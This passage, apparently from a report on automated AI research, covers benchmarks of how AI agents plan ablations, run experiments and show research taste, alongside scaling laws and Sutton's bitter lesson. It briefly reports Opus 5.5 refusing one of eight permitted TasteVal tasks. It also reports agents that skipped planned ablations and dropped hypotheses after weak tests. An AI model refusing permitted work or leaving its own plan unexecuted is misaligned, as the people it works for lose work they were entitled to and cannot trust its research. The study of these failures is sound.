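More runs make a finding more certain under the tested conditions, but they do not show that it holds under others. An AI researcher can therefore keep the experimental design as a standing rule, but it should record each finding with the model, data, scale and companion components that produced it, and re-test the finding when any of these changes. DAGLoop partly does this. It reuses a saved component only if the component's specification, prerequisites and recorded conditions still match. If an earlier component changes, DAGLoop keeps the old result for reference and runs the test again.

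A finding may even depend on the particular program that produced it. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write several programs for each written idea for improving classifiers, then compared the best-scoring program with fresh implementations of the same idea. Under two ways of running the agents, the selected programs beat the baseline by 0.48 and 0.80 percentage points, while fresh implementations beat it by only 0.10 and 0.35. A few tasks produced most of this difference, and on the typical task it was close to zero. The study's main tests also found no clear benefit from judging an idea by several programs instead of one.

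Still, repeating seeds would not have revealed whatever difference there was. Between 69% and 83% of the programs had exactly the same accuracy on all three seeds, while accuracy typically varied by about a percentage point between programs for the same idea. A team testing an idea, not just one program for it, may need to implement it more than once as well as repeat the training.

### How well AI systems plan ablations

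*AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) gives language models two planning tasks. In the first, a model reads a paper up to the end of its method section and proposes five ablations. The test has 83 papers, which contain 230 ablations in total. In the second, the model reads one of 350 conference submissions and proposes two missing ablations, which the benchmark compares with those the reviewers asked for. A panel of three language models decides whether each proposal matches, and the panel agrees only moderately with human judges.

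GPT-5.4, the best system in the current version, found 45% of the target ablations on average across the two tasks, and about a third of its proposals matched a target. Ten PhD students tried a sample from the first task and scored 0.66 on a measure that combines these two rates, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4. Each student picked a paper from a list of 15, which may have helped them a little.

The models were much better at proposing to remove a component than at proposing a replacement for it, and many of their proposed modifications only changed a numerical setting. A proposal that matches none of the original authors' ablations may still be useful, since they may not have run every useful ablation. Abramovich and Chechik checked 105 of GPT-5.4's proposals and found that 58 matched the original authors' ablations and only 7 others were valuable. The other 40 would have used compute for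 little return.

Older models look better in a later benchmark. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models to plan all the experiments for 300 recent papers, and a language model scored each part of the plans from 0 to 5. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 3.99 for its ablations and GPT-5.2 got 3.60. No model scored above 3 for its choice of datasets, baselines or metrics. The two benchmarks measure different things, so the higher ablation scores are not evidence of progress since AblationBench. The scores in the later benchmark do suggest that models are better at listing the experiments a paper needs than at choosing what to compare and how to measure it.

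Agents can also learn how components interact if someone has already defined the components. In WhatWorkedBench, an agent could see the code for a task with four on-off components and measure 10 of the 16 combinations, then had to predict the rest. On a scale where 1 means getting every component's effect right in every combination, DeepSeek Flash averaged 0.82 over 12 tasks, while a standard statistical model using the same measurements scored 0.67. DeepSeek Pro, the larger model, did no better than the statistical model.

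The benchmark also shows that a good result can reveal little about its causes. A simple statistical method found the best combination in 15 of 22 tasks, but in 13 of those 15 its estimate of at least one component's effect was off by more than a tenth of the range of scores. An agent can therefore improve a metric without learning which modifications to keep when conditions change.

### How well they carry out experiments

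Planning an ablation is only useful if the agent runs it. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents write three papers each on 13 computer science topics, 117 in total. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code with K2.5. AI reviewers with access to the code and logs scored each paper on nine qualities, and experimental rigour scored lowest.

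Zhang and colleagues then inspected the papers and logs themselves. They judged 50% of the papers underpowered, meaning that they had too little evidence, for example a single random seed or one small dataset. In 24%, the agent had not carried out its own plan, and some of these papers lacked planned ablations. The share of underpowered papers was 26% for Claude Code, 41% for Codex and 82% for Kimi Code, which planned the most experiments and spent the least time overall.

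More computing power did not fix this. When Zhang and colleagues reran Codex on faster chips, its average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. None of the 117 papers reached the standard of a leading conference. An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts still rated Claude Code's papers about as highly as the average human submission, but a reviewer who reads only the paper can fail to notice that an ablation was never run.

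Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied two cases in much more depth. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference submissions and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

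The agents handled the engineering without help, and the authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable. But the agents abandoned them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that what it was looking for did not exist, reasoning that one reviewer called "a huge leap".

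By the sample-size rule, a real improvement of one standard deviation reaches significance only about 35% of the time with five runs per arm. A researcher who drops every idea that fails such a test will throw away about two-thirds of the ideas that give an improvement of that size. The agents could have run stronger tests, since both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

There were only two cases, and the reviewers, who had their own preferred answers to the questions, knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclosed that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon automate its own research. They repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different agent framework and found the same weaknesses. However, this agent spent its model budget in just over two days and had little left for testing its final idea. Anthropic's agents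 had done far better on weak supervision earlier in the year, but they had a score to improve, while the agents in these two cases had to decide for themselves how much evidence was enough to drop an idea.

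## Favouring methods that scale

The advice to prefer methods that keep improving as computing power grows helps researchers choose what kind of method to work on next. Equal tuning and ablation help much less with that choice, though they help researchers judge existing methods at whatever scale a team can test. Unlike those two principles, the advice depends on a trend, so it could become outdated, and researchers who accept it still disagree about which methods it favours.

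### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards for its actions), gave the principle its best-known form in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). The argument runs as follows:

1. The cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially. Sutton describes this as a generalization of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.
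2. Most researchers plan a project as if the available computing were constant.
3. With constant computing, one of the only ways to do better is to build in human knowledge of the problem. Researchers do this, and at first it works.
4. Over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, far more computing becomes available. Search and learning can use it and keep improving, while the methods with built-in knowledge level off.
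5. General methods that use computation therefore win in the end, and by a large margin.

Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In 1997, Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by searching enormous numbers of positions, while many researchers had been trying to program human understanding of the game.

Every step after the first depends on how fast computing grows compared with the length of a project. Moore's law alone gives growth of about 1.4 times a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the compute used to train notable AI models has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010. The growth has been faster than Moore's law because developers have also spent more each year. Part of the growth that researchers now plan around therefore depends on budgets, which can't multiply at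 that rate indefinitely.

### How to test whether a method scales

A team can measure how much a method gains from compute. Language model developers do this by fitting a scaling law, which predicts a model's loss from its training compute. A common form is

*L* = *L*₀ + *kC*^(−*b*),

where *C* is compute, counted in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), *L*₀ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, *k* sets the starting level and *b* sets how fast the loss falls. On logarithmic axes, *L* − *L*₀ is a straight line with slope −*b*. A test of two methods could go like this:

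1. Train both methods at several compute budgets, each a fixed multiple of the last. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, used five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs to compare training recipes from different years.
2. At each budget, find the best split between model size and amount of text, and tune the learning rate. Patel and Han tuned it at five combinations of size and text, then fitted a formula for the rest.
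3. Repeat the runs from several random seeds.
4. Subtract the floor, fit a line for each method and compare the slopes.
5. Put error bars on the result. Patel and Han simulated new scores from the noise they had measured and repeated the whole calculation each time.
6. Predict the loss of a larger run, then train it. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports such a check for a model that grows during training. The fits covered 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs, and a run at eight times the largest fitted compute landed on the predicted curve.

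Testing a method at five compute budgets, each about 3.2 times the last, takes only 46% more compute than the largest run alone. However, poor tuning does more damage in a comparison across sizes than in a comparison at one size. If the settings suit a method at small sizes but not at large ones, they change the slope of its scaling curve as well as its level, and the error grows the further the curve is extrapolated.

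### Two curves that cross

Suppose method A's loss exceeds the floor by *C*^(−0.05) and method B's by 1.2*C*^(−0.08), where *C* is compute as a multiple of what the team can use today.

| Compute | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.200 |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.830 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.690 |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.574 |

B has the lower loss when 1.2*C*^(−0.08) < *C*^(−0.05). This requires *C*^0.03 > 1.2, so *C* must be above about 436. At the starting compute, B needs about ten times as much compute as A to reach the same loss, so a team that tested only there would drop B. But B can match the loss A reaches at 10,000 times the starting compute with about a third as much compute.

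Whether B is a good bet depends on how soon the team will have 436 times as much compute. If compute quadruples every year, that takes ln 436 / ln 4, or 4.4 years. If it grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, close to the pace of Moore's law, it takes 15 years, and another method may well have replaced both by then. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) forecasts that growth in compute will slow around 2029 as investment and chip manufacturing capacity run short. If compute quadruples every year for two more years and then grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, B overtakes A in about 10 years.

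The estimated date of the crossing is also sensitive to noise. Suppose the team measures both methods at five budgets from 1 to 100, and each loss has a random error of 1%. Even if both curves stay straight, the 95% interval for the crossing runs from about 190 to 1,700 times the starting compute. With errors of 2%, it runs from about 100 to 25,000. The team can therefore be fairly sure that B is catching up but still have little idea when it will take the lead.

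Real curves may not stay straight either. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that the fitted slope depends on the range of compute, and that a simple power law can't predict the eventual levelling off. Accuracy also depends on the choice of formula. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) compared several on runs with more compute than those used for fitting. On one collection of language-model runs, the error was 0.083 for one formula and 0.376 for another.

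Scaling laws for language models have nonetheless been unusually dependable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says they have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but it describes them as empirical regularities rather than guarantees. Scaling laws also predict technical measures, not usefulness. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical improvements were in line with scaling laws.

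### Advice on what to scale

With a slope of 0.05, halving the loss above the floor takes about a million times as much compute, and with a slope of 0.08 it takes about 5,800 times as much. Developers therefore care about details such as how to divide compute between a bigger model and more text, and the principle of favouring scale doesn't tell them how to do that.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws that recommended putting most additional compute into model size. With 100 times as much compute, a team following their formula would make the model about 29 times larger and use about 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the measurement and concluded that model size and text should grow equally, by 10 times each in this example. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat a model four times its size trained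 with about the same compute.

Later researchers traced the 2020 error to how the team ran its tests, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) recount in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Kaplan and colleagues used small models and left the parameters that turn words into numbers out of their parameter count, though these make up a larger share of a small model than of a large one. They also used a warm-up of constant length, which takes up more of a short run than of a long one. These choices distorted the small runs more than the large ones, and so changed the slope.

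Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer who followed the 2020 advice at 2023 scale would have needed 3.7 times as much compute as one who followed the 2022 advice. In the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, the two approaches are almost equally efficient, so nobody could have seen the difference there.

The 2022 advice has also partly expired. It was meant to minimise the compute needed to train a model to a given loss, but companies now also spend heavily on running their models, which favours smaller models trained on more text. Patel and Han write that frontier models are up to 100 times "overtrained" by the Chinchilla standard. Kaplan, Hoffmann and today's developers all favoured scale but drew different practical advice from it.

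### Whether language models follow the lesson

People also disagree about whether large language models are an example of Sutton's lesson. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, treats GPT-3 as strong support for scaling. OpenAI had made it more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network, and it kept improving where many people, including Gwern, had expected diminishing returns.

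Sutton is less impressed by language models. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they use massive computation but also absorb a great deal of human knowledge, because they learn from text that people wrote. On this view, systems that learn from their own experience should eventually overtake them, which would be another case of the bitter lesson. You On AI Field Guide's *The Bitter Lesson* likewise reports that Sutton thinks the present approach falls short of the standard in the final line of his own essay, which calls for agents that can make discoveries as people do.

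The disagreement depends partly on whether text is more like raw data or built-in expertise, and partly on whether the supply of text will run out. Patel and Han point out that nobody is producing another internet, and they say they did not test whether text written by models can make up for this. If it can't, training on text will stop benefiting from extra compute, and Sutton's complaint will apply.

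Recent progress supports both sides. Patel and Han attribute many of the gains of the past two years to reinforcement learning, Sutton's preferred approach. But Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that reinforcement learning started to work for language models largely because training on text had already made them good enough to earn some reward. A researcher in 2020 who favoured methods that scale could have chosen either reinforcement learning or training on text.

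### Brooks and Hooker

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that successful learning systems still depend on human ingenuity, which researchers now put into the algorithms "in a different place and form". Image-recognition networks, for example, are built to assume that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks also objected that such systems need billions of examples where a person may need a handful, that only very large companies can afford the computing, and that Moore's law is slowing.

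The objection about cost was right about who could take part, but so far it has been wrong that growth would stop, since companies have increased their spending for seven years. The point about Moore's law is more serious for Sutton's argument because it concerns the first step. If falling costs contribute less to the growth in compute, the argument depends more on budgets. The point about human ingenuity is compatible with a weaker version of the lesson, in which people still design the methods but choose ones that can use more compute.

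Sara Hooker (2020) challenged the evidence that scaling favours better ideas. She introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better. Researchers had the main ideas behind deep neural networks decades before they had chips that could run them quickly, and for much of that time the ideas looked like failures. Hooker warned that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to try anything different.

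A crossing point can therefore depend on the chips. If method B uses operations that current chips perform slowly, it might need far more than 436 times the starting compute, measured in money, before it beats A. A team that favours "methods that scale" on today's hardware may partly be favouring methods that suit that hardware. Counting FLOPs instead of cost reduces this bias but ignores a cost that the team has to pay.

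Hooker's more recent paper, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argues that smaller models with better training can beat much larger ones. Its examples, according to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, include Llama-3 8B outperforming Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforming BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Hooker's paper also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only the loss in pretraining (the first stage of training, on large amounts of text), and that results on actual tasks are much less regular.

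These comparisons are weaker evidence against scale than they look, because the smaller models are also newer and a model's size alone doesn't determine its training compute. Llama-3 8B was trained on over 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion. Measured as parameters times tokens, Llama-3 8B took roughly a fifth of Falcon 180B's compute, although it has less than a twentieth of the parameters. The examples do show that a team can waste compute by training a large model badly, which the 2022 scaling laws also imply.

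Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, quotes Hooker as saying that most laboratories won't quadruple their models each year because "we're seeing saturation in the architecture". Hooker's new company is a bet on that view.

### How much past progress depended on scale

Gundlach and colleagues found a pattern similar to crossing curves in the history of language models. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms improved efficiency 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, so a developer in 2023 could match a 2012 method's performance with 1/22,000 of the compute. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where this gain came from.

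They first changed one component of a small transformer at a time, including the normalization, the optimizer and the way the model encodes word positions. Most changes saved less than half the compute. With all of them combined, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the recurrent network from the earlier re-tests. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the gains overlapped. Including published estimates for better data, tokenizers and mixture of experts, the total gain was still under 100 times.

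The team then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters and compared the slopes. The LSTM's loss fell more slowly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Removing four post-2017 improvements from the transformer barely changed its slope.

When extended to 2023 scale, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, the curves show a 352-fold gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers. The revised advice on model size and text multiplies that by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms, and on that scale the two changes that depend on compute account for 88% of the total.

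The figure relies on a very long extrapolation. According to the forum comment *I don't think it helps support the idea that it's data*, an earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930 and a share of 89%. Its author thought the close match with the older estimate was too good. The total halved between versions, while the share hardly changed. The two changes still accounted for most of the gains when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slopes by 25% either way. They point out that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

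They also ran no experiments on data, which others think matters more. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025 and scored them on ten language benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOPs, better data helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while better model recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Patel and Han's oldest recipe, GPT-2, is already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest change in the other study. They also say that their models were too small to show many of the gains from better recipes, and that careful selection of text may matter less for larger models. They think much of the work on models made it possible to use more compute at all, by keeping training from becoming unstable or running out of memory.

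Most changes have about the same value at every scale, but a few become much more valuable as scale increases. Tests on small models therefore work well for ordinary changes but can miss the rare ones that matter most. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some algorithms might even reduce performance at small scale and improve it at large scale. To avoid rejecting such an algorithm, a team limited to small runs would have to look at how its effect changes with scale, not only at its scores.

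### From small models to a production model

Automated AI researchers face this problem too, since they mostly run small, fast experiments. In Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, agents studying weak supervision closed nearly all of a performance gap, using a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters and a strong one with 4 billion. Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose models of this size partly because each training run took less than two hours.

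The agents had developed their methods on a dataset of preferences between chat replies. Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied two of these methods to mathematics and coding, allowing changes only to their settings. The best one worked on both. The other relied on the strong model's untrained guesses. It worked on mathematics but failed on code, where those guesses were much weaker.

The team also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method had closed 78% of the gap in the small experiment, but on the production model it improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. It corrects doubtful labels using the strong model's own preferences, which were too faint in the production data to be useful.

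This single failed transfer does not isolate the effect of scale, because the model, the data and the training system all changed at once. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they extracted the model's preferences badly, since they asked only for a one-token choice between two answers and never let the model reason first. Still, a method that looked excellent on small models gave no measurable benefit on the commercially important one.

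They also describe the opposite risk. Ideas that used reinforcement learning, or relied on the model learning from examples in its prompt, mostly failed on the small models because those models weren't capable enough, but might work on larger ones. Agents that search for the best score at one size would discard such ideas, just as a team testing at the starting compute would discard method B.

Developers could reduce both risks by having agents test promising methods on two or three pairs of models of increasing size. If a method closes a smaller share of the gap with each increase, it will probably disappoint in production. If a weak method improves with size, it may deserve more compute than its score alone would justify. Testing at several sizes would cost more than testing at one, but far less than discovering the problem in a production run.

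### If AI labour grows faster than compute

Sutton's advice assumes that computing power grows quickly while the supply of researchers grows slowly. Automated researchers could reverse this. Cunningham and colleagues use two simple models to show how much depends on whether algorithms need compute to be useful. In the usual model, an AI system's capability is *A* × *C*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *C* is the compute. In the alternative, capability is min(*A*, *C*) × *C*, so better algorithms stop helping once *A* exceeds *C*.

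Suppose *A* and *C* both start at 10, which gives a capability of 100 in either model, and AI researchers then raise *A* to 1,000 while compute stays the same. Capability rises to 10,000 in the first model but stays at 100 in the second. If compute then doubles, the second model gives 400, so the new algorithms raise capability there only as compute grows.

Cunningham and colleagues chose the second model as an extreme case to illustrate the results of Gundlach and colleagues. They also offer another explanation for those results. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because growing compute gave them a reason to look for such algorithms and a way to test them. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for better ways of using small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Nobody knows how many better ways they would find, since few people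 have had reason to search hard.

One early test suggests that agents run out of ideas fairly soon when they work on a fixed problem with fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun in which agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, and its returns declined much more slowly. Newer agents may get further, and people had already put a lot of effort into the speedrun.

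More AI labour could also make the tests worse. Suppose the number of ideas grows 100-fold while compute grows 3.3-fold, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly growth in the world's AI chips. Each idea would then get about a thirtieth of the compute it gets now. In the earlier example, method B would look 33% worse than A instead of 20% worse. The agents also use compute that could have gone to experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

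A researcher in this position could still follow the reasoning behind Sutton's advice, which is to prefer methods that benefit from whatever is becoming more plentiful. If that is AI labour, it may be worth building specialised knowledge into a system for each task, because agents could easily do the work and redo it when the task changes. Sutton warned against this kind of work when people had to do it by hand. If compute also keeps growing fourfold each year, a general system could still beat the specialised ones within a few years, so the choice depends on how fast AI labour and compute are each forecast to grow.

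## How much of research judgement general principles supply

Tuning all compared methods equally, running ablations, repeating runs and preferring methods that scale would help in almost any machine-learning project, and doing so takes little knowledge of what currently works. How much an AI researcher can rely on these principles depends on which part of the research it is doing.

### Generating ideas, choosing among them and judging results

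Suppose a team wants a small language model to get better at arithmetic. The team has to think of ideas to try, such as training on worked solutions or splitting long numbers into single digits. It can't test them all, so it has to choose. After running the experiments, it has to judge whether a gain is real and what produced it.

General principles help most with judging results. A team that tunes its baseline, repeats its runs and ablates its changes can tell a real gain from a false one without understanding why a change works.

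The principles are less useful for choosing which idea to pursue. The team can use them to drop an experiment that is too small to detect the expected gain, or an idea whose benefit will probably shrink as models grow. But whether single digits are more promising than worked solutions depends on how current models process numbers and what other teams have already tried.

General principles are least useful for generating ideas, as AM's stall in number theory suggested. Even Sutton's advice only narrows the search, and somebody still has to think of the method.

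### Filtering 200 ideas

Suppose a team has 200 ideas and 10 of them would work. A general filter, based only on principles of method, passes 90% of the good ideas and 50% of the bad ones. A field-specific filter, based on knowledge of current models, passes 80% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones. These rates are illustrative, but the field-specific filter should reject more bad ideas, because many ideas that are easy to test fairly still don't work.

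| Filter | Good ideas left | Bad ideas left | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 190 | 5% |
| General only | 9 | 95 | 8.7% |
| Field-specific only | 8 | 19 | 30% |
| Both | 7.2 | 9.5 | 43% |

Passing a filter multiplies the odds that an idea is good by the filter's pass rate for good ideas divided by its pass rate for bad ones. This ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the general filter and 0.8/0.1 = 8 for the field-specific one. Together they multiply the starting odds of 10 to 190 by 14.4, so an idea that passes both has a 43% chance of being good. Because the ratios multiply, their logarithms add, and the general filter supplies about 22% of the combined logarithm. If it passed only 20% of the bad ideas instead of half, its share would be 42%.

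The 43% estimate depends on the two filters making their mistakes independently. They may not, because the bad ideas an expert misses are probably well planned but rest on a wrong guess about how models behave, and a general filter would pass those too. If it passed all 19 bad ideas that the expert missed, the share of good ideas would stay at about 30% at best.

When the field changes, the field-specific filter may come to pass good and bad ideas at the same rate. Its ratio is then 1, and the share of good ideas falls back to 8.7%. A team that keeps using the filter also loses good ideas. If it still passes 27 of the 200, but at random, the two filters together leave about 14 ideas, of which about 1.2 are good. A team that had dropped the field-specific filter would still have 9 good ideas, but would have to find them among 104.

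The principles matter again when the team tests the remaining ideas. Suppose a sound test, with a tuned baseline and enough runs, confirms 80% of good ideas and 5% of bad ones. After both filters, 92% of the confirmed ideas are good. A careless test that keeps anything scoring above a single run of the baseline would pass about half the bad ideas. If it also passed 80% of the good ones, only 55% of the confirmed ideas would be good.

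On the logarithmic scale, replacing the careless test with the sound one adds almost four times as much as the general filter. In this example, general principles supply 22% of taste if taste means only choosing, and 58% if it also includes judging results. People who agree on these numbers could therefore still disagree about how much of taste is general if they define taste differently.

But filtering ideas reduces the compute needed for sound tests. Detecting an effect of one standard deviation takes 32 runs per idea, so testing the ideas that pass both filters takes about 530 runs. With the general filter alone, testing takes about 3,300. Without the field-specific filter, the team could still find out which ideas work, but it would need about six times as much compute.

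### TasteVal

Benchmarks of research taste show which parts of research AI systems are good at, though they don't measure the two filters separately. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models design experiments and interpret the results when someone else has chosen the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn keep its eight tasks unpublished so that models can't learn the answers. The tasks include selecting training text, fine-tuning models and predicting people's preferences. In a sample task that they wrote but did not use, the model must choose 500 million tokens, from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, that will give a small model the lowest average loss.

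To separate judgement from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn divided the work between two agents. The Researcher, the model under test, describes each experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code and reports the results without interpreting them. The Researcher never sees the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 chip. This division doesn't seem to have hurt performance, since Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it played both roles.

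The human comparison came from 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They spent 4 to 16 hours reading about their topic, then directed the same Coder on the same budget, designing their experiments without AI help. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

The main score is the compute multiplier,

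*M* = *C*_expert(*s*) / *C*_model(*s*),

where *s* is the final score of whichever did worse. For the one that did better, *C*(*s*) is the compute it had used when it first reached *s*. For the other, it is the whole budget. If the model took 20 hours to reach the score that the expert finished with after 40, the multiplier is 2. If the model finished at a score that the expert had passed after 10 hours, it is 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn took the geometric mean over six attempts per task and then over tasks. They compared the oldest and newest models with the experts indirectly, through reference models closer to them in age.

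| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 |
| Best expert attempt | 1.00 | |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 |

Opus 5.5 reached the experts' scores with less than half the compute, at an average cost of $282 per attempt compared with $9,123 for an expert. It refused one of the eight tasks, but its multiplier was almost the same when every model was scored on the other seven. The interval is wide mainly because a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, and there are only eight. The comparison also somewhat favors the experts, because the best of about three expert attempts per task should be roughly 0.85 standard deviations above a typical one, while a model's score averages all six of its attempts.

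The advantage is mostly speed. Measured from a naive starting point, Opus 5.5's final scores were only 1.14 times the experts' (95% interval 1.01 to 1.31). The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, but their final scores have doubled only about every 14.6 months.

### How the models reached their scores

In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. Experts usually made one change per experiment, while Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom abandoned an idea partway through.

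Fable 5.1 still did at least about as well as the experts, so neglecting these principles can't have hurt its results much. This may be because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with little scoring noise. When they repeated 24 experiments with new seeds, the noise was about a fifth of the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. One run is usually enough to detect a change that large, but it would not be enough for most of the transformer modifications that Zhao and colleagues tested, where many gains were smaller than the variation between seeds.

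Weak evidence suggests that more careful habits help even on these tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn made a version of Opus 5.0 think for much longer between experiments. This version often wrote down numerical predictions before an experiment and the conditions under which it would stop early. It was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the ordinary version, but the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement. It also searched the literature more widely, so better knowledge of the field could explain any gain.

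Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model classify 540 of the final submissions by how original they were:

- *Tuned* submissions followed an existing recipe.
- *Composed* submissions combined published components in a new way.
- *Modified* submissions changed the structure of a component.
- *Invented* submissions contained a component that didn't exist in the literature.

It classed none as invented, and found no inventions among about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. But the experts' submissions included no inventions either, as 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The absence of inventions therefore reflects what people and models can do in 40 hours of computing more than a difference between them.

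On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method and the validation data, and told the model only that somebody would score its work. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the metric visible, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with experts who also had to guess it.

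### Whether TasteVal measures taste or optimisation

The main objection to TasteVal is that it measures how efficiently a model improves a given metric, which is only part of taste. *TastyBench*, a 2025 post about measuring taste in language models, distinguishes strategic taste (choosing which mountain to climb) from tactical taste (choosing how to climb it). TasteVal tests only tactical taste. *rTaste* describes TasteVal as measuring how efficiently a model's experiments reach an expert's score on a fixed task, and points out that the agent does not choose the problem in such tests.

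Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, make a broader criticism of automated research that relies on verifiable metrics, arguing that most science requires choosing a direction before any reliable short-term objective exists. The political scientists Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, cite the TasteVal results but describe AI research as a "much cleaner field" than their own.

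Jaffe and Sherburn accept much of this. They say that TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problems, that its tasks are easy to verify and fit on one chip, and that progress on it has come from "shallow and moderate optimization". Progress may slow if further gains require new ideas. They also say the scores may be too low, because they put limited effort into getting the best out of the models and because agents with a budget equal to the cost of the experts might do much better.

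The objection limits what TasteVal shows, but designing experiments and learning from them is a large part of research. In terms of the earlier example, the models have become good at working through a shortlist when every test gives a clear answer. TasteVal provides less evidence about whether they could have drawn up the shortlist or how they would do if the results were noisy.

### Choosing without a score

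Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested models on choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals, a choice that no metric can settle. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. At first, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements the researchers felt strongly about. Requiring a gap of at least two points between the proposals' scores left 92 pairs, on which researchers agreed about 77% of the time.

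The best model, Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. With so few pairs, that figure is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and nearly all the other models were indistinguishable from chance. Baig and colleagues also found that reversing the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

Some of the gap comes from a fault that developers may be able to fix. The models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its question, although their instructions included a rubric against this. On pairs that answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of researchers' past choices, the models often learned shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. These are object-level heuristics about the judges and would stop working once the judges' preferences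 changed.

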